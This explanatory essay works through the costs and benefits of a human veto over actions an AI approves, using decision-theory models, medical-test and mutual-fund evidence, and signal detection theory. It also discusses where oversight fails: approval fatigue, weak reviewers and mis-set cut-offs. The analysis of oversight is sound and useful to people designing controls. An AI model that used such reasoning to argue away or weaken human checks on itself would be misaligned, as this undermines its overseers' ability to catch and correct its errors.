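# When a weak human veto is worth the good actions it blocks

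## What happens to errors when an AI and a human must both agree?

Under conjunctive approval, an action goes ahead only if both an AI system and a human approve it. For example, software might propose a payment, a change to a program or an order for supplies, which a person must confirm before the software carries it out. The person holds a veto, meaning they can stop an action the AI has approved but can't start one. A veto can be worth having even when the person is a worse judge than the AI, because they may notice some of the AI's mistakes. But a worse judge also refuses some good actions, and the benefits of those actions are lost.

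In an invented case, an AI approves 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do net harm. A human reviews them all and refuses 30 of the harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The other 70 harmful actions and 9,405 good ones go ahead.

| | Human approves | Human refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 70 go ahead | 30 stopped | 100 |
| Good actions | 9,405 go ahead | 495 blocked | 9,900 |
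| Total | 9,475 | 525 | 10,000 |

The harmful share, h, is the fraction of AI-approved actions that would do net harm, here 1%. The catch rate, c, is the fraction of those harmful actions that the human refuses, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false-veto rate, f, is the fraction of good actions that the human refuses, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The veto ratio, c/f, is 6, so this human is six times as likely to refuse a harmful action as a good one. But fewer than 6% of the 525 refused actions are harmful, because good actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

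Whether the review was worth having depends on these counts and on the cost ratio, R = C/B, where C is the loss from a harmful action and B the gain from a good one. The threshold probability, B/(B + C), is the chance of harm above which refusing is better than acting. At R = 20 it is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Net benefit is the number of harmful actions stopped minus 1/R times the number of good actions blocked, because blocking R good actions loses as much as stopping one harmful action saves. At R = 20 the 495 blocked actions count as much as 24.75 harmful ones, which leaves a net benefit of 5.25. At R = 10 they count as much as 49.5, and the net benefit is −19.5. Net benefit is positive only when R is above 16.5.

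### Two filters in a row

The AI's 10,000 approvals came from a larger pool of candidates. For example, the pool might have held 11,000 good actions, of which the AI passed 90%, and 1,000 harmful ones, of which it passed 10%. If the AI passes good actions at rate a and harmful ones at rate b, the AI and the human together pass good actions at rate a(1 − f) and harmful ones at rate b(1 − c). In the example, adding the human lowers the pass rate from 90% to 85.5% for good actions and from 10% to 7% for harmful ones.

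Neither c nor f can be less than zero, so neither product can exceed the rate it started from. As long as the AI's own approvals stay the same, adding a veto cannot let through more good actions or more harmful ones, however skilled or clumsy the human is. A human skilled enough that c is larger than f lowers the harmful share of the actions that go ahead, in this case from 1% to 0.74%. A human who refused 5% of all actions at random would leave that share at 1% and block 495 good actions to stop five harmful ones.

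Both c and f must be calculated only from actions that the AI has already approved. Suppose the AI approves 100 of 1,000 harmful candidates, and the human, tested on all 1,000, refuses 600. If the AI also refuses 570 of those 600, the human stops only 30 of the 100 that the AI approved. The correct catch rate is therefore 30%, not the 60% measured across all the harmful candidates.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes a real medical example with all the counts reported. It involves the faecal immunochemical test, which looks for traces of blood in stool. A positive result leads to a colonoscopy. The data cover 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the test twice, 10 of whom had colorectal cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of those 10 and for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer.

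Suppose a clinic sent patients for colonoscopy only after two positive tests. The second test was negative for 91% of all cancer-free patients. If that rate had held for the 129 whom the first test wrongly flagged, about 11 of them would have tested positive again. In fact 63 did, because the second test was negative for only 51% of that group. Requiring two positives would also have missed one of the nine cancers that the first test found. The data included only ten cancers, too few to show how large that loss usually is, and running the same test twice is close to the worst case for repeated mistakes. The same arithmetic applies when an AI and a human must both agree, but finding out how far they share errors requires evidence about AI and people.

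Medical statisticians call the requirement of two positives the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because one negative result makes the combined result negative. Under the OR rule, or "believe the positive", one positive is enough. The OR rule can raise the true-positive and false-positive rates but never lower them. For the stool test, it would have sent 177 cancer-free patients for colonoscopy instead of 129, and found no further cancer in this small group. Fanshawe and colleagues still think the OR rule is the more likely choice for cancer, because doctors most want to avoid missing a case and the AND rule cannot increase the number of cases found. For an AI and a human, an OR rule would let the human start actions that the AI had refused, which a veto does not allow.

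### When two equal reviewers should both agree

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares the two rules in a model of economic systems. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at both of two levels. In a polyarchy, which is a stylised market, a project that one firm rejects may still be accepted by another. A fraction α of the projects are good and gain x₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose x₂ each. Every reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. The reviewers are equally able, err independently, and pass on only their verdicts, not their reasons.

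A project then has a p² chance of acceptance under the AND rule and a p(2 − p) chance under the OR rule. The table applies these formulas to reviewers who approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Its last column assumes 100 projects of each type, with a gain or loss of one unit per project.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 0.64 | 0.09 | 55 |
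| One reviewer alone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 50 |
| Either may approve | 0.96 | 0.51 | 45 |

Which rule is better turns on the split verdicts. Both rules accept a project that two reviewers like and reject a project that two reviewers dislike, so they differ only where the reviewers disagree. A good project splits the reviewers with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), which is 0.32 here, and a bad one with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂), which is 0.42. If projects with a split verdict lose money on average, it is better to require two approvals. In symbols, the AND rule wins when

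αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂).

When good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the AND rule does better than the OR rule, because it rejects an extra 0.32 of the good projects but an extra 0.42 of the bad ones. With 60 good projects for every 40 bad ones, the OR rule does better, accepting 37.2 more good projects than bad ones, compared with 34.8 under the AND rule. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that a second review is worth more when bad projects are more common, and when the loss from a bad project is larger relative to the gain from a good one.

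Which rule is better also depends on how strict the reviewers are. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare the AND rule to electrical components in series and the OR rule to components in parallel. They show that when good and bad projects are equally common, and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the OR rule does better whenever the approval rates for good and bad projects (p₁ and p₂) add up to less than 1. Reviewers who approve 60% of good projects and 10% of bad ones meet that condition. Each reviewer already stops 90% of bad projects, so requiring a second approval mostly removes good ones. Per 100 projects of each type, the OR rule would yield a net gain of 65 units and the AND rule 35.

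All of this treats p₁ and p₂ as fixed. With fixed approval rates, a shortage of good projects favours the AND rule, but this conclusion reversed when Sah and Stiglitz let the reviewers choose how strict to be. In their worked case, with equal gains and losses and uniformly distributed errors of observation, the OR rule does better when good projects make up less than half of the pool. When most projects are bad, reviewers under the OR rule set a bar so high that no bad project clears it, so a second review gives good projects another chance without letting bad ones through. Reviewers under the AND rule never find so high a bar worthwhile. Real people may or may not adjust in this way. In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien found that laboratory subjects with a fixed place in such a pair changed their behaviour, while subjects whose place switched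 at random did not.

The model extends to larger groups. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) considers a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. Raising k lowers the acceptance rates of both good and bad projects, and the best k is higher when the pool of projects is worse. If the pool is so good that even the projects every member would refuse are worth doing on average, the best k is zero and the committee should accept everything without review. This could apply to a human who reviews an AI's approvals, since 99% of the pool in the running example is good.

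Sah and Stiglitz also count the labour and time that reviewing takes. In a hierarchy, the higher level sees only what the lower level has passed, so the human in the running example reads 10,000 proposals instead of 12,000. But the reviews happen in sequence, so every action that goes ahead must first wait for all of them.

### A test on mutual funds

Firms rarely keep a record of the projects they turned down, which makes the model hard to test. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, got around this by studying American mutual funds. Funds must disclose their holdings, so an outsider can see which stocks a fund bought and infer which it passed over. His sample included 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy, over ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007.

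Csaszar sorted the funds using descriptions of their management published by the research firm Morningstar. He counted 324 run by one manager, 233 in which he took several managers to be deciding by consensus (the AND rule), and 52 in which several managers each bought independently (the OR rule). An error of commission was buying a stock that did worse in the following quarter than the average stock the fund might have bought. An error of omission was not buying a stock that did at least as well as that average. To make the funds comparable, he scored each against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from the same list of stocks, and expressed its errors in standard deviations from the random result.

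The two rules differed in the direction the model predicts. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for the consensus funds. Their omission score was 0.15 to 0.17 lower than that of the consensus funds and their commission score 0.15 to 0.18 higher, depending on which other features of the funds Csaszar controlled for. In his simulation, cutting one error by 0.15 without changing the other would raise an annual return of 10% to about 11.3%. But in the actual funds, the rule that reduced one error increased the other by about as much. A fund's two scores added up to close to zero under every arrangement, so no arrangement picked stocks better overall than chance.

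Csaszar's results warrant caution because he observed each fund's structure only once, at the end of 2007, and the funds had chosen their own structures. Where Morningstar named several managers without describing how they worked together, he assumed consensus. His regressions explain only 1 or 2% of the variation in errors, though this is not very surprising given how noisy stock returns are. He detected no effect of structure on errors in selling, which he attributes to funds often selling through automatic orders or for tax reasons, with little deliberation for a decision rule to affect.

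The significant differences were between consensus funds and funds with independent managers. Single-manager funds fell in between on both kinds of error, as the model predicts, but the gap between them and the consensus funds was small and not statistically significant. The study is therefore decent evidence that an AND rule and an OR rule lead to opposite errors, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone who used to decide alone becomes subject to a veto.

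### When the second reviewer is the weaker one

For two equal and independent reviewers, that gap in the evidence would not matter much to the theory. The acceptance rate is p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) under the OR rule. These rates average to p, the rate for a single reviewer, so a single reviewer's result is always halfway between those of the two rules, as 50 was between 55 and 45 above. If requiring two approvals beats the OR rule, it also beats using one reviewer.

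This no longer holds when the AI is strong and the human is weaker. In this version of the example with 12,000 candidate actions, the human is as good as the AI at recognising good actions but worse at recognising harmful ones. Alone, the human would approve 9,900 of the good actions, as the AI does, but 400 of the harmful ones, compared with 100 for the AI. The table gives the value of each arrangement in units of B, the gain from one good action.

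| Who decides | Good actions taken | Harmful actions taken | Value at R = 10 | Value at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 9,900 | 100 | 8,900 | 7,900 |
| Both must approve | 9,405 | 70 | 8,705 | 8,005 |
| Either may approve | 10,395 | 430 | 6,095 | 1,795 |
| Human alone | 9,900 | 400 | 5,900 | 1,900 |

At a cost ratio of 10, requiring both approvals (the AND rule) does much better than the OR rule but worse than letting the AI decide alone. The AI approves 525 actions that the human refuses, of which 30 are harmful, and refuses 825 that the human would approve, of which 330 are harmful. Sah and Stiglitz's test pools all 1,350 actions, and on that pool the AND rule beats the OR rule at any cost ratio above 2.75. But most of the harmful actions are among the 825 that the AI already blocks when it decides alone, so adding a human veto only blocks the other 525.

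A veto should therefore be compared with the AI acting alone, not with the OR rule. The veto changes the outcome only for the 525 actions that the human refuses, of which 495 are good and 30 are harmful. It improves on the AI alone only if those actions would together have done more harm than good, but in that case it helps even if the human's judgment is worse than the AI's.

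## How good must a weak veto be to pay for itself?

A veto pays for itself when it prevents more loss than it causes. For any action the AI has approved, there is a probability of h × c that the action is harmful and the human refuses it, which saves C. There is a probability of (1 − h) × f that the action is good and the human refuses it anyway, which loses B. Reviewing the action also costs an amount k, whatever the human decides. The veto therefore raises expected value when

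h·c·C > (1 − h)·f·B + k.

If reviews cost nothing, k drops out, and dividing both sides by h·f·C leaves

c/f > (1 − h)B/(hC).

The left side is the veto ratio, and the right side is the number of good actions per harmful one, divided by the cost ratio R. In the running example, 6 must be greater than 99/R, so R must be greater than 16.5, the same break-even value as before.

A veto is worth having when the actions it blocks have a negative average value. In the running example, that value is −0.2B at R = 20 and +0.37B at R = 10, so the veto is worth having only at R = 20. In both cases 94% of the refusals are mistakes, so a high share of mistaken refusals does not show that a veto is a bad idea.

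Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same condition for medicine. When a patient is so likely to be ill that a doctor would treat them without a test, testing first can change the decision only by cancelling the treatment, so a negative result works as a veto. The value of the test is the harm that healthy patients avoid by not being treated, minus the benefit that ill patients lose when the test misses their illness, minus the cost and risk of the test.

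### Why accuracy misleads

If the human in the running example approved everything, 99% of the decisions would be right. With the veto, 94.35% are right, counting the 9,405 good actions that go ahead and the 30 harmful ones that the human stops. Yet at R = 20, the total value of the actions is higher with the veto.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is the same as setting R to 1. By that standard, a veto is worthwhile only if it blocks more harmful actions than good ones. If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a human with a false-veto rate of 5% can't meet that standard, because they would block 495 good actions and at most 100 harmful ones.

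Meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of an experimental programme of tornado forecasts in the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), he reported that over 95% of the forecasts were correct, and criticism followed within six months. The figure included forecasts of no tornado, and tornadoes are rare, so someone who never forecast one would also have scored very well. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rescores the forecasts with measures that allow for this, and on one of them they were a 36% improvement on chance. Also in 1884, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed judging such forecasts by their average profit, using a formula that Böttcher and Felder treat as a forerunner of their own.

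The same principle is now standard in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) advises choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, even when another option is more likely to be correct. At R = 20, for example, a human should refuse an action with only a 6% chance of harm.

The European Society of Cardiology made this mistake in its 2013 guideline on stable coronary artery disease, which advised against using non-invasive tests on patients whose probability of disease was below 15% or above 85%. The society reasoned that the tests gave a wrong result about 15% of the time, so testing these patients would cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented. Böttcher and Felder point out that this reasoning counts an unnecessary treatment and a missed one as equally bad. For a patient with a 90% probability of disease, relying on the test would raise the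 chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 15%. But a free and harmless test would still be worth doing if treating a healthy patient did more than 1.6 times as much harm as treating an ill one did good.

Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk assessments, makes a similar error about AI. It correctly subtracts the costs of reviewing and of blocking good output from the losses a reviewer prevents. But it claims oversight adds value only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model. In the running example, the human's decisions on the AI's approvals are less accurate than accepting them all, but the veto still adds value at R = 20.

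Kovrr's claim would be right if every error cost the same. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) analyses such a case, in which software reads figures from financial documents and a person may check them. A wrong figure causes the same loss whether the software or the reviewer is responsible, so review is worthwhile only if it reduces errors by enough to cover its cost. If an error costs $100, a check costs $1 and reviewers leave errors in 0.5% of the figures they check, review is worthwhile only when the software is wrong more than 1.5% of the time.

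### A reviewer barely better than chance

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee a useful veto either. A human who refuses 60% of harmful actions catches twice as many as the human in the running example. But if they also refuse 50% of good actions, the veto ratio is only 1.2, and the veto is worthwhile only when R is above 82.5. The table compares four reviewers of the same 10,000 actions, ignoring the cost of review.

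| Catch rate and false-veto rate | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked | R needed | Change in value at R = 20 | Change in value at R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 10 | 99 | 9.9 | +101B | +401B |
| 30% and 5% | 30 | 495 | 16.5 | +105B | +1,005B |
| 60% and 50% | 60 | 4,950 | 82.5 | −3,750B | −1,950B |
| 50% and 50% | 50 | 4,950 | 99 | −3,950B | −2,450B |

The reviewer who catches 10% of harmful actions needs the lowest R because they refuse so few good ones. The veto ratio determines whether a veto is worthwhile, but not how much value it adds. At R = 50, the reviewer who catches 30% adds more than twice as much value as the one who catches 10%.

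The last reviewer in the table refuses half of all actions at random. This veto helps only above R = 99, where the actions the AI approves do more harm than good overall, so blocking any random selection of them is an improvement. A reviewer barely better than chance can help at a slightly lower R. At R = 90, the AI's actions are worth 900B without a veto and 1,350B with the reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions and blocks 50% of good ones. They are worth 3,105B with the human from the running example, so the nearly random reviewer is still a poor choice if a more selective one is available.

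### What happens when the AI improves

A better AI approves fewer harmful actions, so the human has fewer to stop but still wrongly refuses about as many good ones. With c = 30% and f = 5%, the veto is worthwhile above R = 16.5 when 1% of the AI's approvals are harmful. If the harmful share falls to 0.1%, R must be above 166.5, and at 0.01% it must be above 1,666.5. At 0.01%, the human blocks about 500 good actions in every 10,000 approvals and stops one harmful action in about every 33,000 approvals.

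A fixed human check therefore stops being worthwhile as the AI improves, unless the stakes rise too. When h is small, whether the veto is worthwhile depends on h × C, the expected loss from each action the AI approves. In the running example, the veto is worthwhile as long as this loss is more than about a sixth of B. A tenfold fall in the harmful share doesn't change that result if people also trust the AI with actions that can do ten times as much damage.

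The stakes may well rise. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied how customers use agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' actions in a sample of about a million. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where mistakes do more harm than a bug in a program, and riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common.

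Medical screening has the same problem when a disease is rare. In Germany, a man's chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years is 0.4% at age 45 and 6.7% at 75. Böttcher and Felder calculate that testing men over 65 would be reasonable only if a biopsy did more than ten times as much good for a man with cancer as it did harm to a man without. A more typical estimate is four times as much, and at that ratio testing makes sense only for men whose probability of cancer is between roughly 10% and 50%.

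### When some harms are much larger than others

The calculations so far assume that every harmful action does the same amount of damage, but real harms differ widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, rates them from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file in the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

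To allow for such differences, c must be the fraction of the total loss that the human prevents, and C the average loss per harmful action. In a variation on the running example, 98 of the 100 harmful actions cause a loss of 10B each, and the other two cause a loss of 500B each. The total loss is 1,980B, more than half of it from the two large harms. The table shows three reviewers who each block 495 good actions and so lose 495B.

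| Harmful actions the human stops | Share of harmful actions stopped | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented | Net gain from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 small ones | 30% | 15% | 300B | −195B |
| 28 small ones and both large ones | 30% | 65% | 1,280B | +785B |
| Only the two large ones | 2% | 51% | 1,000B | +505B |

The first two reviewers stop the same number of harmful actions, but only one of them is worth having. The third looks worse than chance, refusing 2% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones. Yet this reviewer adds 505B, because two of the refusals prevent half the total loss. A human who notices only gross errors may therefore be worth far more than you would expect from the number of harmful actions they stop.

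This result depends on very few events. If the third reviewer missed one of the two large harms, the veto would prevent 500B of harm but block good actions worth 495B, so it would barely break even. A record of 100 harmful actions is therefore too short to show whether such a reviewer is worth having. We also can't safely assume that people notice gross errors, since most testers in a study by Anthropic approved a clearly dangerous command.

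The gains from good actions differ too, so f should be the fraction of their total value that the human blocks. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts money instead of transactions in this way when it compares partial automation of payments with human review of every transaction. If the software approves a fraudulent payment, the formula charges automation only with the share of the loss that a human reviewer would have prevented. If the software blocks a fraudulent payment, the formula credits automation only with the share that a reviewer would have missed. It then subtracts a cost for legitimate payments that the software blocks, and gives the cost per review at which automation and full human review are equally good.

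### What reviewing costs

The human in the running example stops 30 harmful actions but has to review all 10,000. At R = 20 the veto gains 105B before the cost of review, or just over 1% of B per action. If a good action gains $10 and a harmful one loses $200, each review can cost at most about 10 cents, which pays for less than 13 seconds of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. At R = 50 the limit rises to about two minutes. A reviewer who hurried to stay within 13 seconds might catch fewer than 30% of the harmful actions, which would lower the limit further.

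The next table gives the cost ratio a veto needs at different harmful shares and review costs, again with c = 30% and f = 5%.

| Harmful share | Free review | Review costs 1% of B | Review costs 10% of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5 | 19.8 | 49.8 |
| 0.1% | 166.5 | 199.8 | 499.8 |
| 0.01% | 1,666.5 | 1,999.8 | 4,999.8 |

Reviewing takes effort, so a check may not be worthwhile even if the reviewer never refuses a good action. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who looks for errors in an AI's drafts and never rejects a sound one. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the drafts contain an error.

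Human review adds delay as well as wages. Kovrr gives the example of a four-minute review in an automated process that would otherwise finish in nine seconds, with every later step waiting for the human. But Kovrr's rule for choosing what to review multiplies the catch rate by the loss from an error and leaves out how often errors occur. In the running example at R = 20, the rule would value each review at 6B, while the correct figure is 0.06B before subtracting the value of the good actions it blocks.

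If nobody can tell the actions apart before reviewing them, the best policy is to review all of them or none, because each review is equally worthwhile. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a similar rule for factories in 1986. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains that the rule sets the point at which a manufacturer should switch from inspecting no incoming units to inspecting all of them. If reviewing some actions has larger expected savings than reviewing others, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a reviewer with limited time should start with the largest expected savings and stop when they no longer justify a review.

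Errors that spread can also justify reviewing only some of the actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent whose unreviewed mistakes do more damage when later actions also go unreviewed. In the book's example, if the expected harm per action is 80% of the cost of a review, humans should review about 92% of the agent's actions, whereas they should review none if errors didn't spread. Even when the expected harm is only a third of the review cost, they should review about a fifth. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and they depend on reviewers catching every error and blocking nothing good. Weak reviewers would prevent less harm for the same cost.

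Sah and Stiglitz show that enough fallible reviewers, combined through a suitable mixture of AND and OR rules, could in principle screen projects perfectly. The only obstacle is the cost of deciding, because each extra level of review improves screening less than the one before, while the total cost rises rapidly.

### Risk, changing behaviour and an unknown harmful share

The break-even condition assumes that a loss of 1,000B is ten times as bad as a loss of 100B. This is reasonable when each loss is small compared with what the organisation can afford, but not when a single action could bankrupt it. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the AI's approvals include a disaster costing 50,000B, which the human would stop 90% of the time. The veto would save 450B on average but still block good actions worth 495B. A firm with reserves of 20,000B could sensibly accept the average net loss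 of 45B, because the veto would reduce its chance of bankruptcy from 1% to 0.1%.

The condition also treats c and f as constant, though both can change with practice, fatigue and the kind of errors the AI makes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve commands stop paying close attention. Anthropic also found that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If such a person refused 5% of good actions throughout, the R needed at a harmful share of 1% would rise from 29 to 99, the same as for refusing at random. But people who pay less attention probably refuse fewer good actions too. If both rates fell in proportion, the R needed to cover the blocked actions would stay the same, but each review would prevent less harm for the time it takes.

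People may also choose to check less carefully when they trust the AI more. In Lijo's example, a worker who knows that 10% of drafts contain an error should spend about 12 minutes on each and will find about 92% of the errors. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, the worker should spend less than a minute on each and will find only 15% of the errors. In both cases, errors remain in about 0.85% of the finished work. A better AI therefore saves time without improving the final result, until it becomes so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

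A catch rate measured in one setting may not apply in another, even if effort stays the same. Böttcher and Felder warn that their accuracy figures for two of the prostate tests came from men who already had raised levels of a marker for the disease, and that the tests may work less well for men at lower risk. Similarly, a human may catch a smaller share of mistakes when an AI is replaced by its successor, because the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

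Applying the condition requires a rough estimate of h, the harmful share. At R = 20, with free review, the veto in the running example stops being worthwhile once h falls below about 0.83%. An auditor using the statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts would have to examine about 360 approved actions and find none harmful to be 95% confident that h was below that level. At R = 200, the break-even share is about 0.083%, and the auditor would have to examine about 3,600.

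Those figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful action. The human in the running example recognises only 30% of them, so it would take about 1,200 clean reviews by that person, instead of 360, to justify the same confidence.

A single rejection can greatly delay the point at which an AI agent may act without approval. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a system in which an agent may perform one type of action without approval after enough consecutive clean approvals, and any rejection resets the count to zero. On average, the agent would need 202 human approvals before it could freely edit documentation and 965 before it could freely change a program's business logic. These totals are six to seven times the required run. By the paper's own account, this is practical only for frequent actions with minor consequences.

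Too much trust usually does more harm than too little. In Lijo's model, when finding an error takes five minutes on average and errors are common, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does loses about 33 minutes per task, compared with about 7 for one who thinks it errs ten times more often. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked business briefs containing nine figures each. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is not evidence of how people would behave.

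## How suspicious should the human be before refusing?

The calculations so far take the catch rate and the false-veto rate as given, but a person can change both by being more or less suspicious. Signal detection theory offers a way to work out how suspicious they should be. Engineers developed it to pick electronic signals out of noise, and David Green and John Swets set out its use in psychology in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for signs that something is wrong.

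Applied to a reviewer of AI actions, the theory assumes that everything the reviewer notices about an action adds up to some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful actions usually produce more of this evidence than good ones, but either kind can look like the other. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between the average evidence from harmful actions and from good ones, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the reviewer can't tell them apart. The cut-off is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer starts to refuse.

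Lowering the cut-off raises both the catch rate and the false-veto rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts on any chance of cancer above 5% might find 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% might raise those rates to 95% and 50%. The radiologist's d′ is between 1.6 and 1.7 in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from the cut-off.

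### Poor eyesight or a poor cut-off

A human may be a weak reviewer because good and harmful actions look alike to them, or because their cut-off for refusing is in the wrong place. If the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread for good and harmful actions, c and f are enough to tell these problems apart. The human in the running example has a d′, a measure of how well they distinguish good from harmful actions, of 1.12 and a cut-off 1.64 standard deviations above the average good action. The earlier reviewer who caught 10% of harmful actions and blocked 1% of good ones has a d′ of 1.04, so they distinguish the actions almost as well but are more reluctant to refuse. The reviewer who caught 60% of harmful actions and blocked 50% of good ones has a d′ of only 0.25.

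Swets and colleagues found badly placed cut-offs in medicine and engineering. Two HIV blood tests, for example, were equally accurate overall, but one found 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other found 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Swets and colleagues could think of no good reason to approve both for the same uses.

People can vary even more. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. Some technicians almost never reported a crack in uncracked metal, while others did so nearly every time. Technicians at the same base were about equally accurate, but accuracy differed widely between bases. An organisation that counted only the cracks its technicians found would have learned little about how well they could tell cracked metal from uncracked.

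### Where the cut-off belongs

The human should refuse an action when the evidence is at least β = (1 − h)B/(hC) times as likely if the action is harmful as if it is good. In the running example at R = 20, β is 99/20, or 4.95. The odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 99 before the human looks at it. Evidence with a ratio of 4.95 raises them to 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1/21, the threshold for refusing.

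The veto ratio had to exceed this same number for the veto to break even. But the veto ratio is an average over all refusals, while the cut-off depends on the least suspicious action that the human refuses. The human in the running example has a veto ratio of 6, which is high enough for the veto to be worth having at R = 20. In their borderline refusals, though, the evidence is only about 3.4 times as likely to appear when the action is harmful as when it is good, so they should let those actions through. Moving to the best cut-off would raise the gain from 105B to about 154B.

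With normal evidence, an amount x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times likelier under harm than under good. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

best cut-off = ln β/d′ + d′/2,

measured from the average good action. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, measure from halfway between the two averages, so their version of the formula leaves out d′/2.

When d′ = 1, h = 1% and R = 20, ln β is about 1.60 and the best cut-off is 2.10. A human using this cut-off catches 13.6% of harmful actions and refuses 1.8% of good ones, gaining about 95B per 10,000 actions. A neutral cut-off is halfway between the average good action and the average harmful one, where the evidence is equally likely under either. The table compares this result with those for other sensitivities.

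| d′ | Best cut-off | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Change in value at best cut-off | Change in value at neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.16% | 0.03% | +0.4B | −2,775B |
| 1 | 2.10 | 13.6% | 1.8% | +95B | −1,672B |
| 1.5 | 1.82 | 37.6% | 3.5% | +409B | −697B |
| 2 | 1.80 | 57.9% | 3.6% | +803B | +112B |

Leaving aside the burden of review, a veto with a well-placed cut-off can't do worse than having no veto, because the human can always raise the cut-off until they refuse nothing. But the gain may be very small. At d′ = 1 it is just under 1% of B per action, so a review burden above about that much outweighs it.

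A less sensitive reviewer should usually refuse less often here. At d′ = 0.5, the best cut-off leads to about three refusals in 10,000 actions, and the veto is practically worthless. Lynn and Barrett explain the principle using someone who walks barefoot through a cluttered room. The person should slow down more in the dark, even though the clutter and the pain of stepping on it are the same, because someone who sees poorly should favour the safer choice more strongly. For a reviewer of mostly good actions at R = 20, the safer choice is to approve.

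*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result. When an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, a general tendency to accept its advice improves performance, although a person who can tell good advice from bad still does better.

These figures are based on normally distributed evidence, but real evidence may be distributed differently. For example, a human who notices only gross errors would have low average sensitivity but could still find some actions well worth refusing.

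### What a misplaced cut-off costs

At the neutral cut-off, the human with d′ = 1 catches 69% of harmful actions instead of 13.6%, but they also refuse 31% of good ones, and the veto loses about 1,670B. A manager who judged reviewers by their catch rate would therefore reward the human for using this cut-off, even though it makes the veto much worse.

Too little suspicion does far less harm in this example. If the same human raised the cut-off from 2.10 to 3, they would catch only 2.3% of harmful actions, but the veto would still gain 32B. Even approving everything would give up only 95B. At these stakes, a reviewer who is unsure where to set the cut-off should therefore err towards setting it too high.

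At much higher stakes, with R = 200, the best cut-off for this human changes to −0.2, which means refusing even some actions that look safer than the average good one. This cut-off would gain about 11,960B, compared with about 10,770B for the neutral cut-off and nothing for approving everything.

The right cut-off also changes with the pool of cases. Swets and colleagues describe manufacturers who chose cut-offs for HIV tests when the tests were used for screening donated blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors started using the tests for diagnosis, although the number infected ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 across the groups tested. If each kind of error had done the same harm in every group, the best β would have ranged from about 3,000 down to nearly 1.

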